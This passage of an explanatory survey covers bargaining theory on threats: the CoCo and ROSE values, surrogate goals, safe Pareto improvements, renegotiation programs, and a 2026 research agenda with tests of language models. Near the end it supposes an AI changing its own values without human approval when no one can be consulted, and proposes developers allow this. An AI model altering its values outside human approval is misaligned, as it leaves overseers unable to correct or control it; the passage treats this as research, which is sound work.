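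### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, reduce the case with payments to a short formula called the cooperative-competitive, or CoCo, value. The players split the largest joint payoff equally, and then the weaker player gives the stronger one half the value of a contest in which each tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. This contest is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and its value is the lead that the stronger player can guarantee.

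Their example has two hot-dog vendors, who can each go to a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers equally if they go to the same place. Together they would earn the most, $680, if the first went to the beach and the second to the airport. In the contest, both go to the beach, where the first earns $300 and the second $100. The first vendor therefore gets half of the $680 plus half of the $200 difference, or $440, and the second gets the remaining $240. To produce this split, the first pays the second $160 to stay at the airport. The payment seems reasonable, since the second vendor would otherwise go to the beach.

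The CoCo value is harder to defend when one side can do serious harm. Suppose Alice has only one action, but she can pay Bob. He can work for their joint benefit or his own, and he may later gain a way to harm her.

| Bob's option | Alice | Bob | Joint payoff | Bob's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 80 | 20 | 100 | −60 |
| Serve himself | 10 | 41 | 51 | 31 |
| Harm Alice | −200 | 30 | −170 | 230 |

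With only the first two options, Bob's largest lead is 31. The CoCo value gives him 50 + 15.5 = 65.5 and leaves Alice 34.5, so he works and she pays him 45.5. If he can also harm her, his largest lead is 230. He then gets 50 + 115 = 165 and Alice gets −65. He still works, but she has to pay him 145, which is more than the 80 she gets from his work. He never uses the harmful option, and using it would leave him worse off than serving himself.

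The same happens in the letter game. If the threatener can either do nothing or inflict the harm, its largest lead over the target is −20 + 100 = 80, so under the CoCo value the target pays it 40, and the threatener doesn't have to commit to carrying out the threat.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, explains why players who expect to divide gains by the CoCo value have a reason to invent worse and worse ways of hurting each other. If one player acquires an option that it doesn't care about and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first player can demand $500 for not using it.

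### Which assumption to give up

Kalai and Kalai proved that the CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

- The players get the largest possible joint payoff.
- A player who does better than the other in every outcome gets more.
- Adding a constant to one player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's share.
- Adding an option that only mixes existing ones changes nothing.
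- A player never loses by having an additional option.

To avoid rewarding threats, a rule has to break at least one of these axioms. Diffractor rejects the last. In Chicken, for example, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does better than one who can swerve. Alice might also pay a great deal to someone who by nature had no choice but to harm her, but that gives her no reason to pay someone who could do something else. Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom by arguing that an arbitrator should not punish players for revealing options that might increase the total.

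Diffractor's first proposal was to change the disagreement point. The players would fall back on an equilibrium instead of the threats that bring the best bargain, so neither would be bluffing. Bob would fall back on serving himself. Dividing the gain over that point equally gives him 65.5, and the harmful option adds nothing because he prefers 41 to 30.

This proposal has two difficulties. Many games have several equilibria, and in Chicken each driver would want to fall back on the one where the other swerves. The result can also change abruptly. If harming Alice gave Bob 41.1 instead of 30, he would prefer it to serving himself. The disagreement point would then become −200 for Alice and 41.1 for Bob, and his share would jump from 65.5 to 170.55, which gives him a reason to learn to enjoy harming her more.

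A commenter also questioned whether an equilibrium is the only sincere fallback. An agent that chooses by policy might really intend to go straight in Chicken if talks fail, so the other driver can't dismiss this as a bluff.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor went on to propose a different rule, the ROSE value. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction." For two players who can pay each other, it is

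R₁ = ½*M* + ½(S₁ − S₂)

R₂ = ½*M* + ½(S₂ − S₁)

- *M* is the largest joint payoff.
- S₁ is the most the first player could extract by moving first. For each of its strategies, including random ones, we take the largest joint payoff that the second player's reply could produce, and subtract the most that the second player could get for itself by replying selfishly. S₁ is the highest result.
- S₂ is the same quantity with the players reversed.

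The formula sets each player's ROSE value to the average of what it gets in two imaginary negotiations. In one, the first player chooses a strategy, and the second would reply selfishly, so the first pays it just enough to choose the reply that is best for them jointly. This leaves the first player with S₁. The second player then proposes switching to the best plan overall, guaranteeing the first player S₁ and keeping the rest, *M* − S₁. In the other negotiation, the players swap roles.

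If Alice moves first, Bob could get 41 by serving himself, so he will work only if she pays him 21 on top of the 20 he gets from working. She keeps 100 − 41 = 59. If Bob moves first, he can again secure 41, and Alice keeps 59. The harmful option makes no difference, because in both cases Bob's share depends on the most he can get for himself.

The table compares the three rules. In the last column, harming Alice pays Bob slightly more than serving himself.

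| Rule | No harmful option | Harm pays Bob 30 | Harm pays Bob 41.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | Alice 34.5, Bob 65.5 | Alice −65, Bob 165 | Alice −70.55, Bob 170.55 |
| Equal split from an equilibrium | Alice 34.5, Bob 65.5 | Alice 34.5, Bob 65.5 | Alice −70.55, Bob 170.55 |
| ROSE value | Alice 59, Bob 41 | Alice 59, Bob 41 | Alice 58.9, Bob 41.1 |

In the letter game, if the threatener can only do nothing or inflict the harm, the ROSE value gives both sides 0.

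The order of moves matters more in Chicken. With the payoffs used earlier, the largest joint payoff is 0. Whoever moves first goes straight and gets 10, and the other gets −10. Averaged over the two possible orders, each driver gets 0.

Diffractor states the aim as an axiom of threat resistance. Suppose every player receives buttons that destroy any finite amount of utility, its own or anyone else's. Pressing one has no other effect and can accompany any other action. A rule is threat-resistant if adding these buttons never changes what anyone gets. The ROSE value is threat-resistant because a button pressed by the first mover lowers the joint payoff and the other player's selfish payoff by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels the effect. The CoCo value is not threat-resistant, because the buttons increase the lead that their owner can threaten to take.

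### Why Bob gets exactly 41

When Alice can do nothing except pay, the ROSE value is the only rule that satisfies threat resistance and four other conditions. The four are that each player gets at least what it can guarantee alone, the players reach the largest joint payoff, options that only duplicate existing ones don't matter, and Bob never loses by having more options. Chicken casts doubt on the last condition, but it is more plausible here because Alice has no actions to adapt to Bob's.

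The proof starts with a simpler game and changes it step by step into the real one:

1. Suppose Bob can either work or press a special button that gives Alice 59 and himself 41. He can guarantee himself 41 by pressing it. Alice is sure of at least 59, since she gets 59 or 80 and can refuse to pay. The joint payoff is at most 100, so Bob must get 41 and Alice 59.
2. Give both players the buttons that destroy utility. By threat resistance, their shares stay the same.
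3. Add the options of serving himself and harming Alice. Neither player does better under these options than with the special button, so Bob could already produce the same results by pressing that button and then destroying some utility. The new options are duplicates and change nothing.
4. Remove the special button and the destructive ones. Bob now has fewer options, so he can't get more than 41. But he can still guarantee himself 41 by serving himself, so he gets exactly that. The largest joint payoff is still 100, which leaves Alice 59.

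Bob is now back in the original game. Diffractor has a similar proof for games in which both players have several actions, but is not entirely satisfied with it because its assumptions are less obvious.

### Conditional threats and ordinary prices

The destructive buttons in the axiom cause harm whatever the other side does, but most threats are conditional. Suppose the threatener in the letter game can commit to inflicting the harm unless the target pays 60. If the threatener moves first, the target's best selfish reply is to pay, so the threatener gets 60. If the target moves first, it commits to refusing, and the threatener does best to leave it alone. The ROSE value averages the outcomes of the two orders, which gives the threatener 30 and the target −30.

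Diffractor acknowledges this limit. A conditional threat earns an amount proportional to what it could extract, not to the harm. If the harm in the letter game rose from 100 to 10,000, the threatener would still get 30. But with the harm at 100, the threatener could raise its demand to 99 and get 49.5. If both sides developed very good conditional threats, the result would be close to the average of the two outcomes in which one side wins outright.

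Removing the reward for conditional threats could also remove the profit from honest trade. One reader imagined a baker who has already made some bread and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The ROSE value gives the baker one cent, just enough that he prefers to hand it over. If the baker phoned before baking and the ingredients cost $1, the reader added, the customer would agree to pay $1.01, which covers the baker's costs but leaves him almost nothing to live on. The CoCo value gives more to people who help others. In a game from Kalai and Kalai (2011), *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, one player can give up $1 to bring the other $3. The CoCo value has the second player pay $2, so that each gains $1, while the ROSE value only compensates the first player for the $1 given up.

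The baker does better if he can set a firm price. Suppose the bread is worth $4 to the customer and he can bind himself to throw it away unless she pays $4. He gets $4 if he moves first and nothing if she does, so the ROSE value gives each of them $2. The same calculation gives the threatener 30. The rule treats a seller's firm price and an extortionist's demand alike, as did most of the tests for recognizing a threat.

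Diffractor later reported finding a candidate rule that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but said that a lot of work remained.

### A bomb in a group house

Game theorists usually extend a two-player rule to larger groups with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s. If the players join a group one at a time and each receives whatever it adds to the group's payoff, a player's Shapley value is the average amount it receives over all possible orders of joining.

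To use this method, we have to know what each partial group is worth while everyone else is outside it. The economist John Harsanyi calculated this with Nash's contest, treating the group and the outsiders as two players who each try to get ahead of the other. Kohlberg and Neyman give axioms for the resulting value. One axiom, which is almost the opposite of threat resistance, requires everyone to get zero if the largest total payoff is zero and no group can force a lead over the rest. Kohlberg and Neyman want the value to reflect the power to threaten, and they apply it to questions such as how much an official could gain from the authority to grant building permits.

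Diffractor first tried to combine the Shapley value with the ROSE value for two players, but this gave some players less than they could guarantee themselves alone. The example is a group house with a bomb that will destroy everything unless someone gives it a dollar. Treated as a player, the bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. The residents get nothing if it explodes, and all have far more than a dollar at stake.

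The bomb can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, so it needs a dollar not to explode. A group that includes the bomb has to pay that dollar, while a group that doesn't can leave the cost to the other side. The bomb therefore lowers the value of any group it joins by 1, unless it joins first or last. In a house with nine residents, it joins in one of the eight middle positions in 80 percent of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is −0.8. The residents would pay it only 20 cents, so it would explode.

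Diffractor's repair is to rank all the players in order, instead of dividing them into two groups, and work out a negotiation for every possible order. With three players, the third is ready to act selfishly once the others have moved. The second plans to offer the third just enough to cooperate, and the first plans to offer the second enough to give up that plan. The second then proposes a better plan for the first two, and the third proposes a better plan for all three. Each proposer guarantees the earlier players what they had already secured and keeps the rest. The ROSE value is the average of the results over all orders.

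Under the repaired rule, every player gets at least what it can guarantee alone and at most its highest payoff in the game without side payments. Both limits are 0 for the bomb, so the residents pay it exactly one dollar. The repaired rule remains threat-resistant and produces the largest total payoff.

### When several divisions qualify

The calculations so far assume that players can pay each other in something they value in the same way. When they have no such currency, Diffractor uses an imaginary one. We pick an outcome that can't be improved for everyone, find the exchange rate between the players' utilities at which it has the highest total utility, and calculate the ROSE values at that rate. The outcome is a solution if it gives each player their ROSE value. Diffractor has not proved that every game has such an outcome.

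In simple bargaining problems, the ROSE approach uses the disagreement point only to limit how much each side can ask for, since the other can walk away. Suppose again that two sides are dividing 10 units and the second side would lose 4 if they failed to agree. Neither can ask for more than the whole 10, so they get 5 each, where the Nash rule gave them 7 and 3. But if the second side could get 6 elsewhere, the first could ask for at most 4, and both rules would then give the first side 2 and the second 8. A side therefore still benefits from having a good alternative, but it gains nothing by making failure worse for the other side unless that lets it demand more.

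A practical test is to compare a division with a coin toss in which the winner chooses any outcome the loser would not walk away from. Any division that follows the ROSE approach gives both sides at least as much as they could expect from the toss.

But more than one division may qualify, and each side may favour a different one. Diffractor suggests bargaining over which to choose, and repeating this as needed. Each round should guarantee both sides more, until they are arguing over very little. Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, proves that a related procedure works for two players. If they disagree, chance picks one of them to choose the outcome. Neither will accept less than it expects from this lottery, so some deals are ruled out. Applying the same reasoning to the remaining deals at least halves their range each time, until only one is left. Diffractor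 has not proved that repeated ROSE bargaining narrows the options in this way. A reader objected that an obstinate player could still threaten to destroy everything to win the last small share.

Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* also starts from a randomly chosen dictator who has to keep the others willing to take part, and extends the idea to players with private information. Diffractor left open how to do this for the ROSE value. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, give groups' threats a more limited role than Nash gave to individual ones. They let what a group could get by itself restrict which deals are possible, but don't subtract it when they measure the gains. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) keeps the older approach and extends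 the threat-based value to games with many players and changing circumstances.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* cites Diffractor's work as a possible way to choose a disagreement point. But nobody has yet derived the ROSE value from simpler assumptions about how agents decide. The axioms describe a division that two agents might accept if neither wanted to reward threats. They don't give Bob a reason to accept 41 if he thinks Alice will pay him 165. Two agents that favour different rules can also still end up in conflict.

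## Limiting the damage when a threat is carried out

Agents that cannot agree on how to divide gains may still agree that some failures are worse than others. Opposing armies, for example, have sometimes sent out one fighter each instead of fighting a battle. Each side kept its claim and still risked losing, but far fewer people died. Methods of this kind replace the harm that follows a refusal, or a clash of demands, with something less harmful. They are not meant to stop threats or to change who concedes what.

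### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a new goal that a target adopts so that threateners will aim at it instead of anything the target originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center, which does research aimed at preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. Tobias Baumann named the idea and published the first account of it in 2017.

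Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines that Alice expects someone to threaten to kill her unless she hands over money. She changes her goals so that she also strongly wants to prevent a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. A threatener can now threaten to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and the threatener carries out this threat, the result is a new sphere rather than her death.

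In the letter game, the surrogate threat could be that the threatener will destroy 20 of its own money. The target treats this as seriously as the real harm of 100, so it gives in to either threat equally often. In the earlier example, a target that yielded to 24 percent of letters lost 90.4 per letter on average. If every letter threatens the surrogate goal instead, the target loses only 0.24 × 60 = 14.4, judged by its original goals. If the real harm were 10,000, the target would still lose 14.4 with the surrogate goal, compared with about 7,600 without it. The threatener's payoffs stay the same, so sending a letter still loses it money on average.

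The target only needs a policy of conceding to surrogate threats as often as it would to equally credible threats against its real goals, and doesn't have to acquire a new desire (DiGiovanni 2026, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*). Baumann notes that an agent following UDT would adopt such a policy without changing its goals if it was the best policy.

### Getting the threatener to switch

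If the threatener would lose 20 by carrying out either threat, it has no reason to prefer the surrogate. The target can give it a reason by choosing a surrogate threat with a slightly smaller loss for the threatener, but this also makes threatening more attractive. Suppose the target still yields 24 percent of the time. If the threatener would lose 19 by carrying out the surrogate threat, its expected payoff from sending a letter is 0.24 × 60 − 0.76 × 19 = −0.04. If it would lose 18, its expected payoff is +0.72, so it sends the letter.

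The target can also end up paying more to settle when a threat costs the threatener less to carry out. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) estimates this effect with the Nash bargaining solution. If the threat is fully credible, the target pays half the difference between the harm it fears and the threatener's cost. In the letter game this payment is 40, but it rises to 45 if the surrogate threat costs the threatener only 10.

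Baumann therefore wants surrogate goals to leave threats as attractive as they were before. A surrogate that made them less attractive might also cause trouble, because threateners could punish Alice for adopting it by targeting her original goals. But the right balance is hard to find because platinum may become cheap or scarce, and some threateners may find spheres easier to make than others do. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

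The threatener also has to believe that Alice cares about the sphere. Once she cares, she has a reason to hide it, since nobody would make the sphere except to threaten her. So it is easier for her to announce the new goal before she adopts it. The surrogate goal must also be separate from her original goals. If she chose "prevent murder," a single death threat would target both the surrogate and her original goals.

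Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought of a similar idea independently, objected that such a goal is unstable. An agent that really dreads platinum spheres would want to protect itself from threats to make them, either by dropping the goal or by adding a second surrogate. Baumann replied that the agent could commit to keeping its new goals, and that the problem does not seem to arise for an agent following UDT. A commenter suggested basing the surrogate goal on something that sometimes happens naturally, so the agent has a reason to keep preventing it even if nobody makes threats.

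### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can act on a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In their introductory example, Alice says she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. The surrogate threat is to burn the $100 instead. They wanted the model representing Bob to give in to both threats equally often.

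The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt. Another was to fine-tune the model on surrogate threats paired with its own responses to the matching ordinary threats. In a third method, the model checked whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model rewrote the threat as an ordinary one and responded to the rewritten scenario in a fresh context. The fresh context matters because the model may be less likely to give in if it has information showing that the threat is harmless. In a variant, the researchers also trained the model to do the rewriting.

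The training and stepwise methods matched the two kinds of response about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The stepwise method had the fewest side effects, since the model responds as usual to anything it doesn't classify as a surrogate threat. Prompting and training had strong unwanted effects on some models and in some tests.

These results show that a model can respond to threats to burn money much as it responds to threats of real harm. The experiments did not test whether threateners would believe in the surrogate goal or target it instead. All the training used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model.

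### The Demand Game

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the general idea with an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, dispute a desert that contains oil. Each country chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

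| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia: army, demand | Bobbesia: army, refrain | Bobbesia: no army, demand | Bobbesia: no army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country leaves the decision to a delegate whose judgement it trusts. Raising an army is better whatever the other side does, so both delegates raise one. If both also make demands, the countries fight a war and each get a payoff of −3.

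The countries can instead tell their delegates to raise no army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3 to each side. The delegates then face the same payoffs as when both had armies (−3, −3; 2, 0; 0, 2; and 1, 1), so they should make the same demands as before. But if both demand the desert, no war follows, and the countries actually get 1 each.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each delegate demands the desert with probability 1/4, so their demands clash one time in 16. The agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these probabilities, because the agreement replaces war with something better for both and changes nothing else.

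Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other's giving the same one, since a country without an army would get −5 against a country with one. Oesterheld and Conitzer's formal definition is

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

- Γ is the original game.
- Γˢ is the game that the players tell their delegates to play.
- Π gives the outcome that the delegates reach in a game.
- u gives the original players' payoffs from that outcome.

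Showing that an agreement meets this definition relies on two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that a delegate never chooses an option if another option is better whatever the other delegates do. The second is that delegates play two games in the same way if the games differ only in how the options are labelled and in the scale of the payoffs.

The Demand Game already contains a harmless copy of the conflict. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how players can build a copy if they can also pay each other. In its version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, the driver who swerves gets 1 and the other gets 5. Driver 2 can also concede, which gives Driver 1 a payoff of 8 and Driver 2 a payoff of 0. Driver 2 would never normally concede, because swerving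 is always better for Driver 2.

The drivers agree to write their choices on paper and to turn every payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5. If the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve," the second concedes and the first pays the second 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare," a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise has both swerve, for an expected payoff of −2 each. The agreement keeps some risk of a crash because removing it entirely would change the drivers' reasons to dare.

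Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players sell outsiders contracts whose payouts depend on what the players write. SPIs then exist in almost every game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. In experiments on randomly generated games, payments between players made SPIs much more common and more valuable than earlier methods did.

### Renegotiation programs

Agents may also want an SPI when they have definite beliefs about each other and choose their strategies separately. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this case with programs that can read one another. In their example, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting between their owners in one of three time slots. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own owner's favourite, there is no meeting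 and both owners get 0.

A renegotiation program keeps the assistant's original strategy, called its default, and adds a fallback:

```
RENEGOTIATE(other):
    if other is also a renegotiation program:
        result = outcome of the two defaults against each other
        if both programs name the same improvement on result:
            play this side's part in the improvement
        otherwise:
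            play this side's part in result
    otherwise:
        play the default against other
```

If both programs name slot 3 as the improvement on having no meeting, each owner gets 1. Both assistants still begin by insisting on their favourite slots, and neither loses anything if the other has no such program.

But the programs might name different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute. So in a second version, each program lists a set of outcomes it would accept. This set can depend on how the other program chooses its own. If the sets overlap, the programs play an outcome in the overlap that they cannot improve for both sides.

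DiGiovanni and colleagues use such sets to prove the conditional guarantee mentioned earlier, that nobody ends up worse off than by conceding completely. If a clash would leave a player below that level, the player can add outcomes that raise its own payoff to at least that level but give the other side no more than complete concession would, unless the other side was already getting more. Adding these outcomes doesn't make the player worse off if the other side doesn't respond by bargaining harder. When both players extend their sets in this way, the sets overlap.

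In the version of Chicken used earlier, a driver who concedes completely gets −10. Two drivers with these programs could replace a certain crash, which gives each of them −100, with a lottery that has a 10 percent chance of a crash and otherwise makes both swerve. Each then gets −10 on average.

The result guarantees nothing better than this level, because a player who expects the other to give way may not want to offer more. It could still prevent the worst conflicts. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, give the example of two powers that would each rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. They would avoid annihilation if they committed independently, could verify each other's commitments and held suitable beliefs.

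### Whether cheaper conflict leads to higher demands

An SPI leaves everyone at least as well off if the agents' underlying strategies stay the same. But agents may ask for more once conflict does little harm, as with descending offers.

In Chicken, suppose the programs change each driver's payoff from a clash from −100 to −10. If each driver goes straight 10 percent of the time, as they normally would, they average −1 each without the programs and −0.1 with them. But with the programs, swerving no longer has any advantage. Against a driver who goes straight, both choices give −10, and against one who swerves, going straight gives 10 instead of 0. If both drivers respond by always going straight, each gets −10 every time, which is much worse than the −1 they average without the programs.

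The same problem could remove the reason for refusing threats. In the letter game, the threatener would get 0 if it conceded completely, and the target would get −60 if the target did. If the fallback gave them those payoffs, the threatener would no longer lose 20 after a refusal. It could then write to anyone without risking a loss, and refusal would no longer deter it. A surrogate goal avoids this if the threatener still loses about 20 by carrying out the surrogate threat.

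DiGiovanni's agenda considers two conditions that could keep demands from rising:

- **Participation independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had not joined the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would not join.

A driver who always goes straight because it expects others to have renegotiation programs meets the first condition, since it treats everyone alike. It fails the second, because it would have been more careful if it had expected to meet drivers without these programs. If such a driver also goes straight when they meet, the two actually crash. It is still unclear whether the first condition is enough or agents should also insist on the second.

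DiGiovanni compares foreknowledge independence with an objection by Vojtech Kovarik, who argued that SPIs work fully as intended only if agents otherwise act as though SPIs did not exist. This condition can fail without anyone intending it. If companies keep whichever negotiating agents earn the most, aggressive agents will be favoured when conflict does little damage. Also, if a target loses nothing it originally valued when a surrogate threat is carried out, it has a reason to appoint an agent that always refuses. A threatener that foresees this will go back to threatening what the target originally valued.

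Programs that can read each other's code can in principle check what an agent would otherwise have demanded, but a company dealing with another company's AI system might not be able to. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study agreements between players, assuming that the players can credibly reveal how they would have played. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent with a surrogate goal might avoid this problem if it fully controls the bargaining, because other agents would then only have to verify its goals. Whether this works is still an open question.

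The proof about renegotiation programs has a related weakness. It assumes that nobody bargains harder against a player for offering the fallback. But the program offers the fallback even to opponents that do bargain harder, so they risk little by doing so. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the program should make the offer only to opponents that don't exploit it. This change looks straightforward, but he hasn't yet confirmed that it works. Agents that refuse to use SPIs at all might also demand more from any agent known to use them, without examining its program in detail.

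### Better than what?

Oesterheld has identified another gap in the argument: even if an SPI improves on some default way of bargaining, this doesn't show that agents should choose it over every other strategy. With a surrogate goal, the target in the letter game loses 14.4 per letter, compared with 90.4 under the default. But if it refused every letter and threateners predicted this perfectly, it would lose nothing.

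One reply is that the target should adopt the surrogate goal first and then decide separately whether to refuse threats. If refusal fails to deter a threatener, the threat falls on something harmless. The order matters because a target that has already settled its policy on threats may have done so expecting the surrogate to absorb the damage. DiGiovanni and colleagues pursue another reply, looking for changes that improve on any strategy the agents might have chosen, so that the improvement doesn't depend on a particular default. That would close Oesterheld's gap, but agents would still need a reason to adopt the change before they knew how the bargaining would go.

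### The 2026 agenda and tests of AI models

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published a research agenda on SPIs in April 2026, expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but worries that early systems, or the people in charge of them, could make this impossible by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could allow an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone.

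The agenda includes plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for such a commitment. Other tests would check whether models suggest SPIs where they are clearly useful, understand what an SPI is, and look for safer options before making an important and irreversible decision. The Center also wants to test whether giving models written material about SPIs improves their behaviour.

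It expects clear failures in only a small share of high-stakes bargaining prompts and is unsure how much tests of current models will reveal about later ones. Its researchers have the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes how the tests should work and what should count as a clear failure. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first tests of whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, but gives no failure rates. The Center was also building a benchmark of how well models understand SPIs, though a shortage of researchers was slowing the work.
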